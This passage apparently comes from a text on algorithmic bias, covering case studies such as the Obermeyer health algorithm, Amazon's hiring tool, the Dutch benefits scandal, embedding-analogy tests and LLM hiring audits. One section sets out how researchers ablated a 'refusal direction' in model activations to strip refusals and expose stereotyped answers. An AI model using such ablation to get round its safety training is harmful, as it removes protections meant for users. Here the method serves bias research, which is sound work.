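The algorithm clearly fails this test when $Y$ is the number of chronic conditions, but roughly passes when $Y$ is medical spending. At the median score, medical spending in the following year was $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict spending, and it did that about equally well for both groups.

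Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. So when a black and a white patient have the same predicted cost, the black patient is likely to be sicker. Better cost predictions would not remove this gap. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer ones may find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work. They also point to black patients' distrust of the health system and to doctors' attitudes. In a trial they cite, black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was black.

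Spending is a proxy label here, and the model can be biased without relying on a shortcut. Two records that differed only in race would get identical scores, because race isn't an input.

#### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
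|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the total spending than the old one but almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is what the programmes mainly try to prevent. So the hospital would have lost little by choosing chronic conditions as the label.

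A better-known figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of black patients above the threshold, comes from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The result shows how large the gap was, but the swaps relied on patients' actual health, information that no model has in advance.

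The count of chronic conditions could still understate Black patients' needs. Black patients in the study were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. Both labels also rest on the health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With a label that combined health and cost, but the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

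#### What delayed the discovery

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, its inputs, its label and the patients' medical records, including laboratory results. Most outside researchers can't get these data, because companies keep their algorithms secret and hospitals must protect patients' privacy. Without the medical records, even someone with the full code could not have measured the gap in illness.

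But people in the industry knew which label the algorithm used. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew both facts had reason to compare the scores with patients' health.

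A readable model would probably not have exposed the fault sooner. It would have shown sensible-looking weights for diagnoses, medicines and past costs, and the main clue would have been the name of the quantity it predicted. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend a different kind of transparency, in which developers diagram what causes what. For this algorithm, arrows would lead from ethnicity to access to care, and from access to cost, which would have made the problem with the label hard to miss. Data alone usually can't show which diagram is right, so the developers would also have needed advice from people who study access to care.

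### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is a famous example of biased training data, but the public evidence about it is thin. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

A company's team in Edinburgh reportedly began working in 2014 on software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

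Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models also recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results.

Dastin gives no measurement of the bias and doesn't explain how the team found it. He also doesn't establish that any woman was denied a job because of the tool. His sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Later accounts can sound more certain. For example, the title of Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies that Amazon had been using the tool.

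The report also doesn't make clear what label the model was trained to predict. Dastin attributes the bias to most of the CVs coming from men, but that alone isn't enough to produce it. If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each group, the word "women's" would not help a model predict who got the job unless it was correlated with something else that affected hiring.

So either Amazon had hired women less often than men, or the team had trained the models to look for CVs that resembled earlier ones. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman assumes something like the second explanation and argues that a tool of this kind is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Both explanations blame human choices but call for different remedies. If past hiring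 was unfair, collecting more CVs from women won't help while the label stays the same.

The data also cannot explain everything a model does. If Amazon's team had trained several versions of each model on the same data, some might have penalised "women's" less, just as some of D'Amour and colleagues' versions of BERT relied less on gender than others.

Opacity doesn't seem to have delayed Amazon's discovery of the bias much, since its specialists noticed it about a year after the project began. Secrecy kept outsiders from learning about it until 2018, and job applicants may never know that an employer has used such software. A readable model would have made the penalty for "women's" obvious, but probably not the problem with "executed". A recruiter reading 50,000 weights would have had little reason to object to that word, and the team had 500 such models.

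### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, paid parents in advance and checked their claims later. From 2011 politicians pushed the office to concentrate on fraud, and the pressure grew after a criminal group claimed benefits in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

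#### Nationality in the risk model

The office used a risk model from 2013 to 2019 to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. The points produced a risk score between 0 and 1, and each month the office sent the 100 highest-scoring applications to caseworkers.

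One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one answer and −1 for the other. The director of the benefits office confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. Nationality alone could not produce a high score.

The regulator found that the model did not use dual nationality, because anyone with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch. A press account in the AI Incident Database, however, describes dual nationality as a major risk indicator. The office did store second nationalities unlawfully, and its staff used them in fraud investigations.

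The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains that the office included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Nationality has some bearing on childcare benefit, because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully. But the regulator concluded that the office could have used lawful residence as the indicator, and that using nationality was therefore unnecessary and discriminatory.

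The ministry's letter also describes whom the model selected. Among the highest scores, the ministry found too many people without Dutch nationality, people without a partner and families with incomes under €20,000. The benefit rules could explain part of this, since the poorest families receive the largest payments, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

The labels may have been faulty too. According to the letter, caseworkers sometimes wrongly cut benefits because parents had not sent documents or the office had failed to record them properly. If the office used those cases as examples of incorrect applications, it trained the model on its own errors. The office also trained the model on applications the model itself had selected, though it added some random ones, which would have limited the distortion.

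#### What happened after selection

A high score led to a manual check, not directly to a loss of money, though new applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. The office applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could lead to a large repayment, sometimes thousands of euros. Families chosen for checks at random would have faced the same rules and the same risk of lost documents. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which answers questions about its report on the scandal, describes the risk model as a small but important part of what went wrong.

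Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. In January 2014 the office received a warning about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, it retrieved data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,047 who had claimed childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not discover why such a limited warning had led to such a broad search. The office's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, staff made a similar search for Bulgarians.

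The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later found that the office had deliberately sought out and exceeded the limits of enforcement. The government's audit service confirmed that both the model and the staff had used nationality.

The data protection authority judged both uses discriminatory, but said the evidence of racial discrimination was insufficient. It did not find that the office had intended a racial distinction or could have foreseen one. Amnesty International says racial profiling was built into the model's design. The two disagree partly about whether a distinction by nationality is also a distinction by ethnic origin.

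#### A fault in plain sight

The scorecard was readable, and at least one outsider, the deputy ombudsman, questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013. After the office explained its rules, the deputy accepted that they were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice. The office kept the indicator for childcare benefit until October 2018, then removed it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

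The delay was mainly due to concealment. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and corrected that statement only in 2019. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, accused the tax authority of misleading his investigators several times. The caseworkers knew neither the risk score nor why the model had selected a family, so they could not have given parents this information.

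In 2021 the ministry told parliament that it could not share the model itself because it was an IT application that could not easily be turned into readable documents. But the regulator already had eight of the model's scorecards, and the ministry attached more than 70 documents to its letter.

So it was not enough for the office to have a readable model in its files. Rudin would also have recommended publishing it, which might have helped parents to challenge the points for nationality. The office drew a similar lesson when it designed a replacement, which tells caseworkers why it selected an application so that they can tell the applicant. In 2021 the office began a trial of the replacement on 500 applications for rent benefit.

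### Comparing algorithms with people

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who turns down an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, and a court has to infer the truth from incomplete evidence. People who build an algorithm have to state what it should predict, which inputs it may use and which examples it should learn from. If they keep records of these choices, an investigator can examine each one.

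The investigator can also run experiments that nobody could run on a manager, such as submitting counterfactual pairs or retraining the model on a different label. None of this requires following the model's internal calculations. The argument is about detecting discrimination, so it doesn't imply that algorithms discriminate less than people do.

Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues could trace the disparity to one choice and measure what happened when they changed it, but they could not examine the doctors' decisions in the same way. The table compares the patients who joined the programme with groups of the same size that the researchers selected by simulation.

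| How patients entered the programme | Black patients |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted spending overall | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The doctors could see patient information that might have corrected the score, but enrolment was close to a random choice among patients with similar scores. The researchers can't tell how much of this was due to the doctors, because administrative rules also affected enrolment. Either way, human review corrected much less of the bias than a better label would have.

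The Dutch case shows how much the argument depends on records. From the scorecards, the regulator could establish that the childcare model had used nationality from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The office had not documented earlier training, so the regulator could not confirm the tax authority's statement that the indicator dated from 2013. It learned even less about the human searches, because an employee had deleted the monthly counts of applications by nationality, citing privacy rules. The regulator could no longer determine how often staff had run them or what they had done with the results.

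An organisation that expects an investigation therefore has a reason to keep poor records, whether people or software make its decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the advantages they describe are not automatic, and want the law to require organisations to keep the data and a record of the objective. Without that requirement, an algorithm may be harder to investigate than a caseworker, because a court can at least question the caseworker under oath.

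## Are the biased analogies in the models or in the tests?

An investigator with good records and full access can still reach the wrong conclusion if the test is faulty. The most famous example of bias in a language system is the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", which researchers obtained from a word embedding in 2016. Critics later pointed out that the usual software could not have returned "computer programmer" for "woman", however neutral the embedding was.

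### How an embedding completes an analogy

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Differences between vectors can capture relationships. The step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". To complete "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?", the software therefore computes $b - a + c$ and looks for the word $d$ whose vector is closest to the result:

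$$d^* = \underset{d \,\notin\, \{a,\,b,\,c\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(d,\; b - a + c)$$

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a public embedding trained on Google News articles, which represents each of 3 million words and phrases as 300 numbers. The embedding completed "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" with "Japan", but it also completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker" and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

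They then searched for gendered pairs systematically, so that nobody had to think of an occupation first. Starting from "she" and "he", they scored pairs of words $x$ and $y$ by

$$S(x, y) = \begin{cases} \cos(\text{she} - \text{he},\; x - y) & \text{if } \lVert x - y \rVert \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$, set to 1, excludes pairs of unrelated words. Ten American crowd workers judged each of 150 high-scoring pairs. At least five of the ten considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon or sewing and carpentry, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king.

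### The answer the software could not give

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the condition under "arg max" in the first formula stops the software from returning any of the three words in the question. The rule exists because analogies traditionally have four different terms. It suits "man is to king as woman is to", where people expect a new word. But the unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to" is presumably "doctor", and the rule excludes it.

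A small invented embedding shows the effect. Each word has three numbers. The first represents gender, with positive values for female, and the other two represent the rest of the word's meaning. The target is

$$\text{doctor} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (0,9,0) - (-1,4,8) + (1,4,8) = (2,9,0)$$

| Word | Vector | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (0, 9, 0) | 0.98 |
| nurse | (4, 7, 4) | 0.86 |
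| surgeon | (−1, 8, 4) | 0.84 |
| woman | (1, 4, 8) | 0.46 |
| man | (−1, 4, 8) | 0.41 |

"Doctor" is exactly neutral in this embedding and is by far the closest word to the target, but the software excludes it and returns "nurse". Someone who saw only that answer might wrongly conclude that the embedding associates "doctor" with men.

The answer still reveals a gendered association, but it belongs to "nurse" and not to "doctor". Apart from "doctor" itself, the word most similar to "doctor" is "surgeon", with a cosine similarity of 0.89 against 0.78 for "nurse". Adding the step from "man" to "woman" moves "nurse" ahead of "surgeon" because "nurse" leans female.

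Nissim and colleagues removed the ban on returning words from the query and repeated the famous queries on the Google News embedding. "He is to doctor as she is to" now returned "doctor" instead of "nurse", and the programmer analogy returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". With "man" and "woman" in place of "he" and "she", even the standard method returned "gynecologist" rather than "nurse", which may reflect the patients' gender rather than the doctor's. When the researchers asked for the equivalent of a doctor for "dog", they got "veterinarian".

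Neither version of the test can settle whether the bias is in the embedding. The new answers are weak evidence of neutrality, because removing the ban also spoils analogies unrelated to stereotypes. On a standard set of test questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the software repeated the second word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from "man" to "woman" is often too short to reach another word, so a method that is allowed to answer "doctor" may do so even if the embedding associates doctors with men.

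The systematic search avoids only some of these problems. A pair made of the same word twice scores zero, so "doctor" and "doctor" can't appear in the results. The search also depends on two settings, the threshold $\delta$ and the number of words it considers, and there are no correct answers to check them against. Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to".

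| Most frequent words considered | $\delta = 0.8$ | $\delta = 1.0$ | $\delta = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse_midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a threshold of 1.0 and the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded "gynecologist" by a small margin.

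People also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that had the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" in its title. Manzini's team had accidentally entered the query backwards, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake and published new examples, some of which the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed in a conference speech. Nissim and colleagues found that for five of the six new examples, the embedding ranked a word from the query above the answer Manzini's team reported.

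The model's opacity can't explain this confusion. Anyone could download the Google News embedding and the code, and the 2013 paper that introduced the method mentioned the ban. But from the reactions to their first draft, Nissim and colleagues concluded that many researchers did not know about it.

### Tests that can come out neutral

Nissim and colleagues do not claim that embeddings are free of bias. They cite other evidence that embeddings contain human prejudices, including a test that doesn't ask for a word at all. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured how much closer a word $w$ is to one set of words $A$ than to another set $B$:

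$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, a) \;-\; \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w, b)$$

In the invented embedding, with "woman" as $A$ and "man" as $B$, "nurse" scores 0.10, "surgeon" −0.02 and "doctor" exactly 0, so a neutral word can get a neutral result.

The full test compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as men's and women's names. It divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation across all the target words:

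$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

The researchers checked whether a difference could be due to chance by shuffling the target words between the two sets. Eight men's names and eight women's names can be divided into two equal sets in 12,870 ways. With career words as $A$ and family words as $B$, no more than about a dozen of those divisions gave a difference as large as the original division into men's and women's names did.

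Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychological studies that used the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words into paired categories, and the psychologist measures which pairings they sort faster. The embedding, GloVe, was trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Target words | Compared with | Effect in the embedding | Effect in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.50 | 1.35 |
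| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Men's and women's names | Career and family words | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics and arts | Male and female words | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Science and arts | Male and female words | 1.24 | 1.47 |

In every row, the first target goes with the first set of comparison words, and this consistent direction is what matters. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the last two columns directly, because one reflects variation between words and the other variation between people.

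The effect sizes are easy to misread because they don't measure the absolute strength of the associations. If every association in the embedding were ten times weaker, $d$ would stay the same, because the standard deviation would shrink too. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), notes that the effect size can't exceed 2. So 1.81 means the test separates men's names from women's names very cleanly, but the gap may still be too small to affect a decision. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution for another reason, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

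Because the researchers used the psychologists' lists, they couldn't pick words to get the result they wanted, but they could test only stereotypes that psychologists had already studied. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) removed that limit with an algorithm that generates the tests. Given a list of American names, the algorithm found racial, gender, religious and age biases in three public embeddings, and crowd workers confirmed that most of these biases matched human stereotypes. The associations are therefore unlikely to be a product of the word lists.

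Some of the associations are also accurate. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's name is associated with women and the share of women in that occupation in the United States. This is useful for studying the labour market through text, but an employer ranking CVs should not want it. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking 127 almost identical web pages of computer science students. If the embedding places "computer science" nearer to "John" than to "Mary", it could move John's page up. An association test alone cannot show that this happens in practice.

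### Debiasing that hid the pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a repair. They combined ten pairs such as "she" and "he" into a single gender direction $g$, a vector of length one. For each word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of its vector that lies along that direction and rescaled the rest:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

A further step made neutral words equally similar to both members of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", so by that measure the bias was gone.

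In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether gender could still be recovered from the supposedly neutral words. They also tested a second method, by Zhao and colleagues, which trains a new embedding to concentrate gender in one number that users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters, without giving it any gender information, and checked whether the clusters matched the words' original leaning. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

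| Method | Clusters before | Clusters after | Classifier before | Classifier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Most words keep their old neighbours after the repair. "Nurse" is no longer especially close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also associated with women in the original embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect links. In the Google News embedding, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Gonen and Goldberg object that Bolukbasi and colleagues treated these links mostly as a side issue.

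Some of the remaining clusters probably reflect subject matter. The most strongly gendered words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "training_camp" on the other, and any good embedding should keep words about sport together. But a CV classifier that never sees an applicant's gender could still discriminate by learning to associate one cluster of words with the people an employer used to hire, much as Amazon's tool reportedly learned to favour "executed". Gonen and Goldberg consider this kind of discrimination more likely than any arising from analogies, which they call "party tricks".

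Their result is also a reason to judge a repair by its effect on decisions. Karvonen and Marks's edit to hiring models, like the repair to the embedding, works along one direction for each attribute, so a low value along that direction would be weak evidence that the bias was gone. The stronger evidence is that the gaps in interview decisions shrank, even when the only hint of a candidate's race was an alumni network.

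### The label that Google removed

A user found the fault in Google Photos without a special test. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, noticed that the newly launched app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both black, under the heading "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied about two hours later and asked to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out how it had happened. Google told the BBC that it was "appalled" (*Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*).

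Google immediately removed the gorilla label and blocked searches for gorillas. A news report from the time, reproduced on Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015), describes this as temporary. Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a test of the app on 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. The app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. Apple's photo app had the same problem. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) concludes that Google had simply blocked the category.

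The cause remains unclear. Zunger mentioned obscured faces and the need to process contrast differently for different skin tones and lighting, but these are general difficulties in image recognition and don't establish what caused this error. The training data may have contained too few black people, or the model may have relied on some cue in the lighting or background. Researchers would need the model, its training data and altered versions of the photographs to tell which explanation is right. Alciné's screenshot proves that the product made a grossly offensive mistake, but not how often it did so or whether a shortcut was responsible.

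Removing the label protected users from a repeat of the insult. It also meant that outsiders could no longer check whether the underlying model had improved, because the app would never return "gorilla" either way.

### Language models that decline to answer

Refusals cause the same difficulty in tests of language models. Developers train these models to avoid offensive statements, so a model asked which ethnic group is most likely to commit crimes will usually decline to answer. A benchmark may count the refusal as a fair answer.

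*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bai and colleagues asked indirect questions that did not offer the model a way to decline, and found stereotyped associations in models that had given neutral replies to direct questions. They also reported that GPT-4 declined to choose in 98% of its answers on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Many BBQ questions are deliberately written without the information needed to answer them, so "unknown" is often correct. Still, if a model almost always declines, its answers show very little about how it would choose if a task required a choice.

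Himelstein and colleagues kept the direct questions and interfered with the model's ability to refuse. They recorded its activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a refusal direction $r$. In one version of the method, they removed the part of every activation $x$ that lay along it, with $\hat{r}$ as the direction scaled to length one:

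$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

The operation resembles the repair to the Google News embedding, but here it is used to expose a bias rather than remove one. The model then had to say which group from a list it associated most with a description, such as a strong job candidate. Over many questions, a model with no preference would choose every group equally often. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose "American" as the nationality of a strong job candidate 810% more often than an even split would predict. If the list had ten nationalities, the model would have chosen "American" 91% of the time.

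Altering a model could itself create the preferences that the researchers report, so they ran several checks. The requests they used to define the refusal direction did not refer to social identity. On BBQ, the altered model's bias scores stayed close to the original's when "unknown" was an available answer. When the researchers removed that option, the original model still declined to answer 69% of the time, while the altered model declined 37% of the time and gave more strongly biased answers.

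The objection to the analogies partly applies here. "I can't tell" is the right answer to a question about which nationality makes the best employee, and the researchers suppressed it. Unlike the analogy test, theirs can still come out neutral, because a model could spread its forced choices evenly. A strong preference is therefore evidence of an association, as it was in the embeddings. But a recruiter wouldn't normally ask a model to choose between nationalities, and a forced choice between groups doesn't show how the model would treat two applicants with full CVs.

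### Why the hiring studies disagree

When Karvonen and Marks changed the names on CVs, the gaps they found in recent language models favoured black applicants, as did those that Arcuschin and colleagues found with an automated pipeline. The associations in embeddings would suggest that a hiring model prefers white applicants. Caliskan and colleagues tested an embedding with names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs, identical apart from the names. Employers offered interviews to applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often, and the embedding placed those names closer to pleasant words.

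The models differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Caliskan and colleagues tested an embedding learned from web text, whereas modern language models get further training to make them behave acceptably. That training could suppress an association in the model's decisions or even reverse its effect. In any case, an employer can't infer from the associations in an embedding which applicants a model will favour.

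Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, used a different design and found gaps in the other direction. They took about 10,000 real candidate-job pairings from 2023 and 2024, removed names and other personal details from the CVs, and asked nine general-purpose language models to score how well each candidate suited the job. They counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection, then compared selection rates by candidates' self-reported race and gender.

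Their main measure was the impact ratio, the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. GPT-4o selected 59.3% of Native American candidates and 76.6% of Asian candidates, which gives

$$\frac{59.3}{76.6} = 0.774$$

Eight of the nine models had a racial ratio below 0.8, and the ninth, DeepSeek R1, had a ratio of 0.809. The gap between black and white candidates was much smaller than these ratios suggest. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of black candidates and 68.5% of white ones, and Llama 4 Maverick selected 53.7% and 56.9%. Llama 4 Maverick also selected men more often than women (55.8% against 51.8%), while GPT-4o selected them at almost equal rates.

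These are differences in outcomes, and the study can't establish that any model relied on race or gender. The models never saw the candidates' names, but a CV can contain other cues, such as a historically black college. The candidates also had different careers, so some of the difference may come from those cues and some from experience or qualifications. A model could even favour a black applicant over an otherwise identical white one and still select fewer black applicants overall.

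Anzenberg and colleagues compared language models with Match Score, a specialised hiring model made by their employer, Eightfold.ai, so an independent test would be more convincing. Match Score had the best racial ratio, 0.957, and predicted which candidates had succeeded more accurately than the language models did. But success meant an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so any bias in the employers' decisions also affects the measure of accuracy.

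Earlier studies had also reached different conclusions. Anzenberg and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Gaebler and colleagues changed only race or gender on CVs and found no significant differences. They also cite studies that did find gender or racial bias in language models, including one by Wilson and Caliskan from 2024.

| Study | Models | What differed between applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
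| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 | Only race or gender | No significant difference |
| Karvonen and Marks | Four open-weight and three commercial models | Only names, pronouns or affiliations | Gaps under realistic prompts, favouring black candidates and women |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven models from 2025 | Only names, pronouns or other markers | Gaps of 2.7 to 5.1 points in most models, favouring black candidates and women |
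| Anzenberg and colleagues | Nine general-purpose models | Everything in a real CV except personal details | Slightly lower selection of black than white candidates by the two models with detailed results |

Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement in the table. The first three studies measured the effect of changing one attribute, and none found a gap against black candidates or women. The fourth measured outcomes for real groups of applicants, whose CVs differ in many ways. Differences between the first three could come from the models, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 are much older than the others, or from the prompts, which made a large difference in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

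The task may matter as much as the prompt. Karvonen and Marks used the same information technology CVs as Arcuschin and colleagues, so the preference for women that both studies found could be specific to male-dominated jobs.

The best-supported finding is that gendered and racial associations exist, because they appear in different embeddings, with word lists from psychologists and with lists that an algorithm generated. The claim that language models discriminate in a particular direction has much less support, because the direction depends on the model, the prompt and the job. The newest models in these hiring studies date from 2025, so an employer who uses a 2026 model would have to test that model with the prompt and the kind of CVs it will receive.

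## Can anyone find a cue they do not suspect?

People can find a cue they did not suspect. Researchers test hiring models for race and gender because people have long discriminated on those grounds, but nobody had a similar reason to test a horse classifier for a photographer's tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with heatmaps. This one success doesn't show how often people miss such cues, because researchers can't report shortcuts that nobody finds. To measure that, researchers have to plant a cue, keep it secret from the people looking for shortcuts, and count how often they notice it.

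### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports the classic test of whether explanations of a network's decisions can reveal a cue that the user does not suspect. In its hypothetical example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in X-rays, and nobody has told her that it relies on a hospital's tag.

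Their main task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages, from infancy to after puberty. They also used knee X-rays and dog photographs. They altered the training images of one class, such as the children who had not reached puberty, by adding a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

They then checked that the model had really learned the cue. Their spurious score takes images that don't contain the cue $c$ and that the model does not assign to the affected class $j$. It measures how often the model switches to that class when the cue is added:

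$$\text{score}(c, j) = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moved 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. This test with counterfactual pairs gives a clear answer because the researchers knew which cue to add.

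They tried three types of explanation. Four feature-attribution methods produced heatmaps. For TCAV, a concept method, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag, and TCAV measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to that concept inside the model. The third type ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the model's error for a given image.

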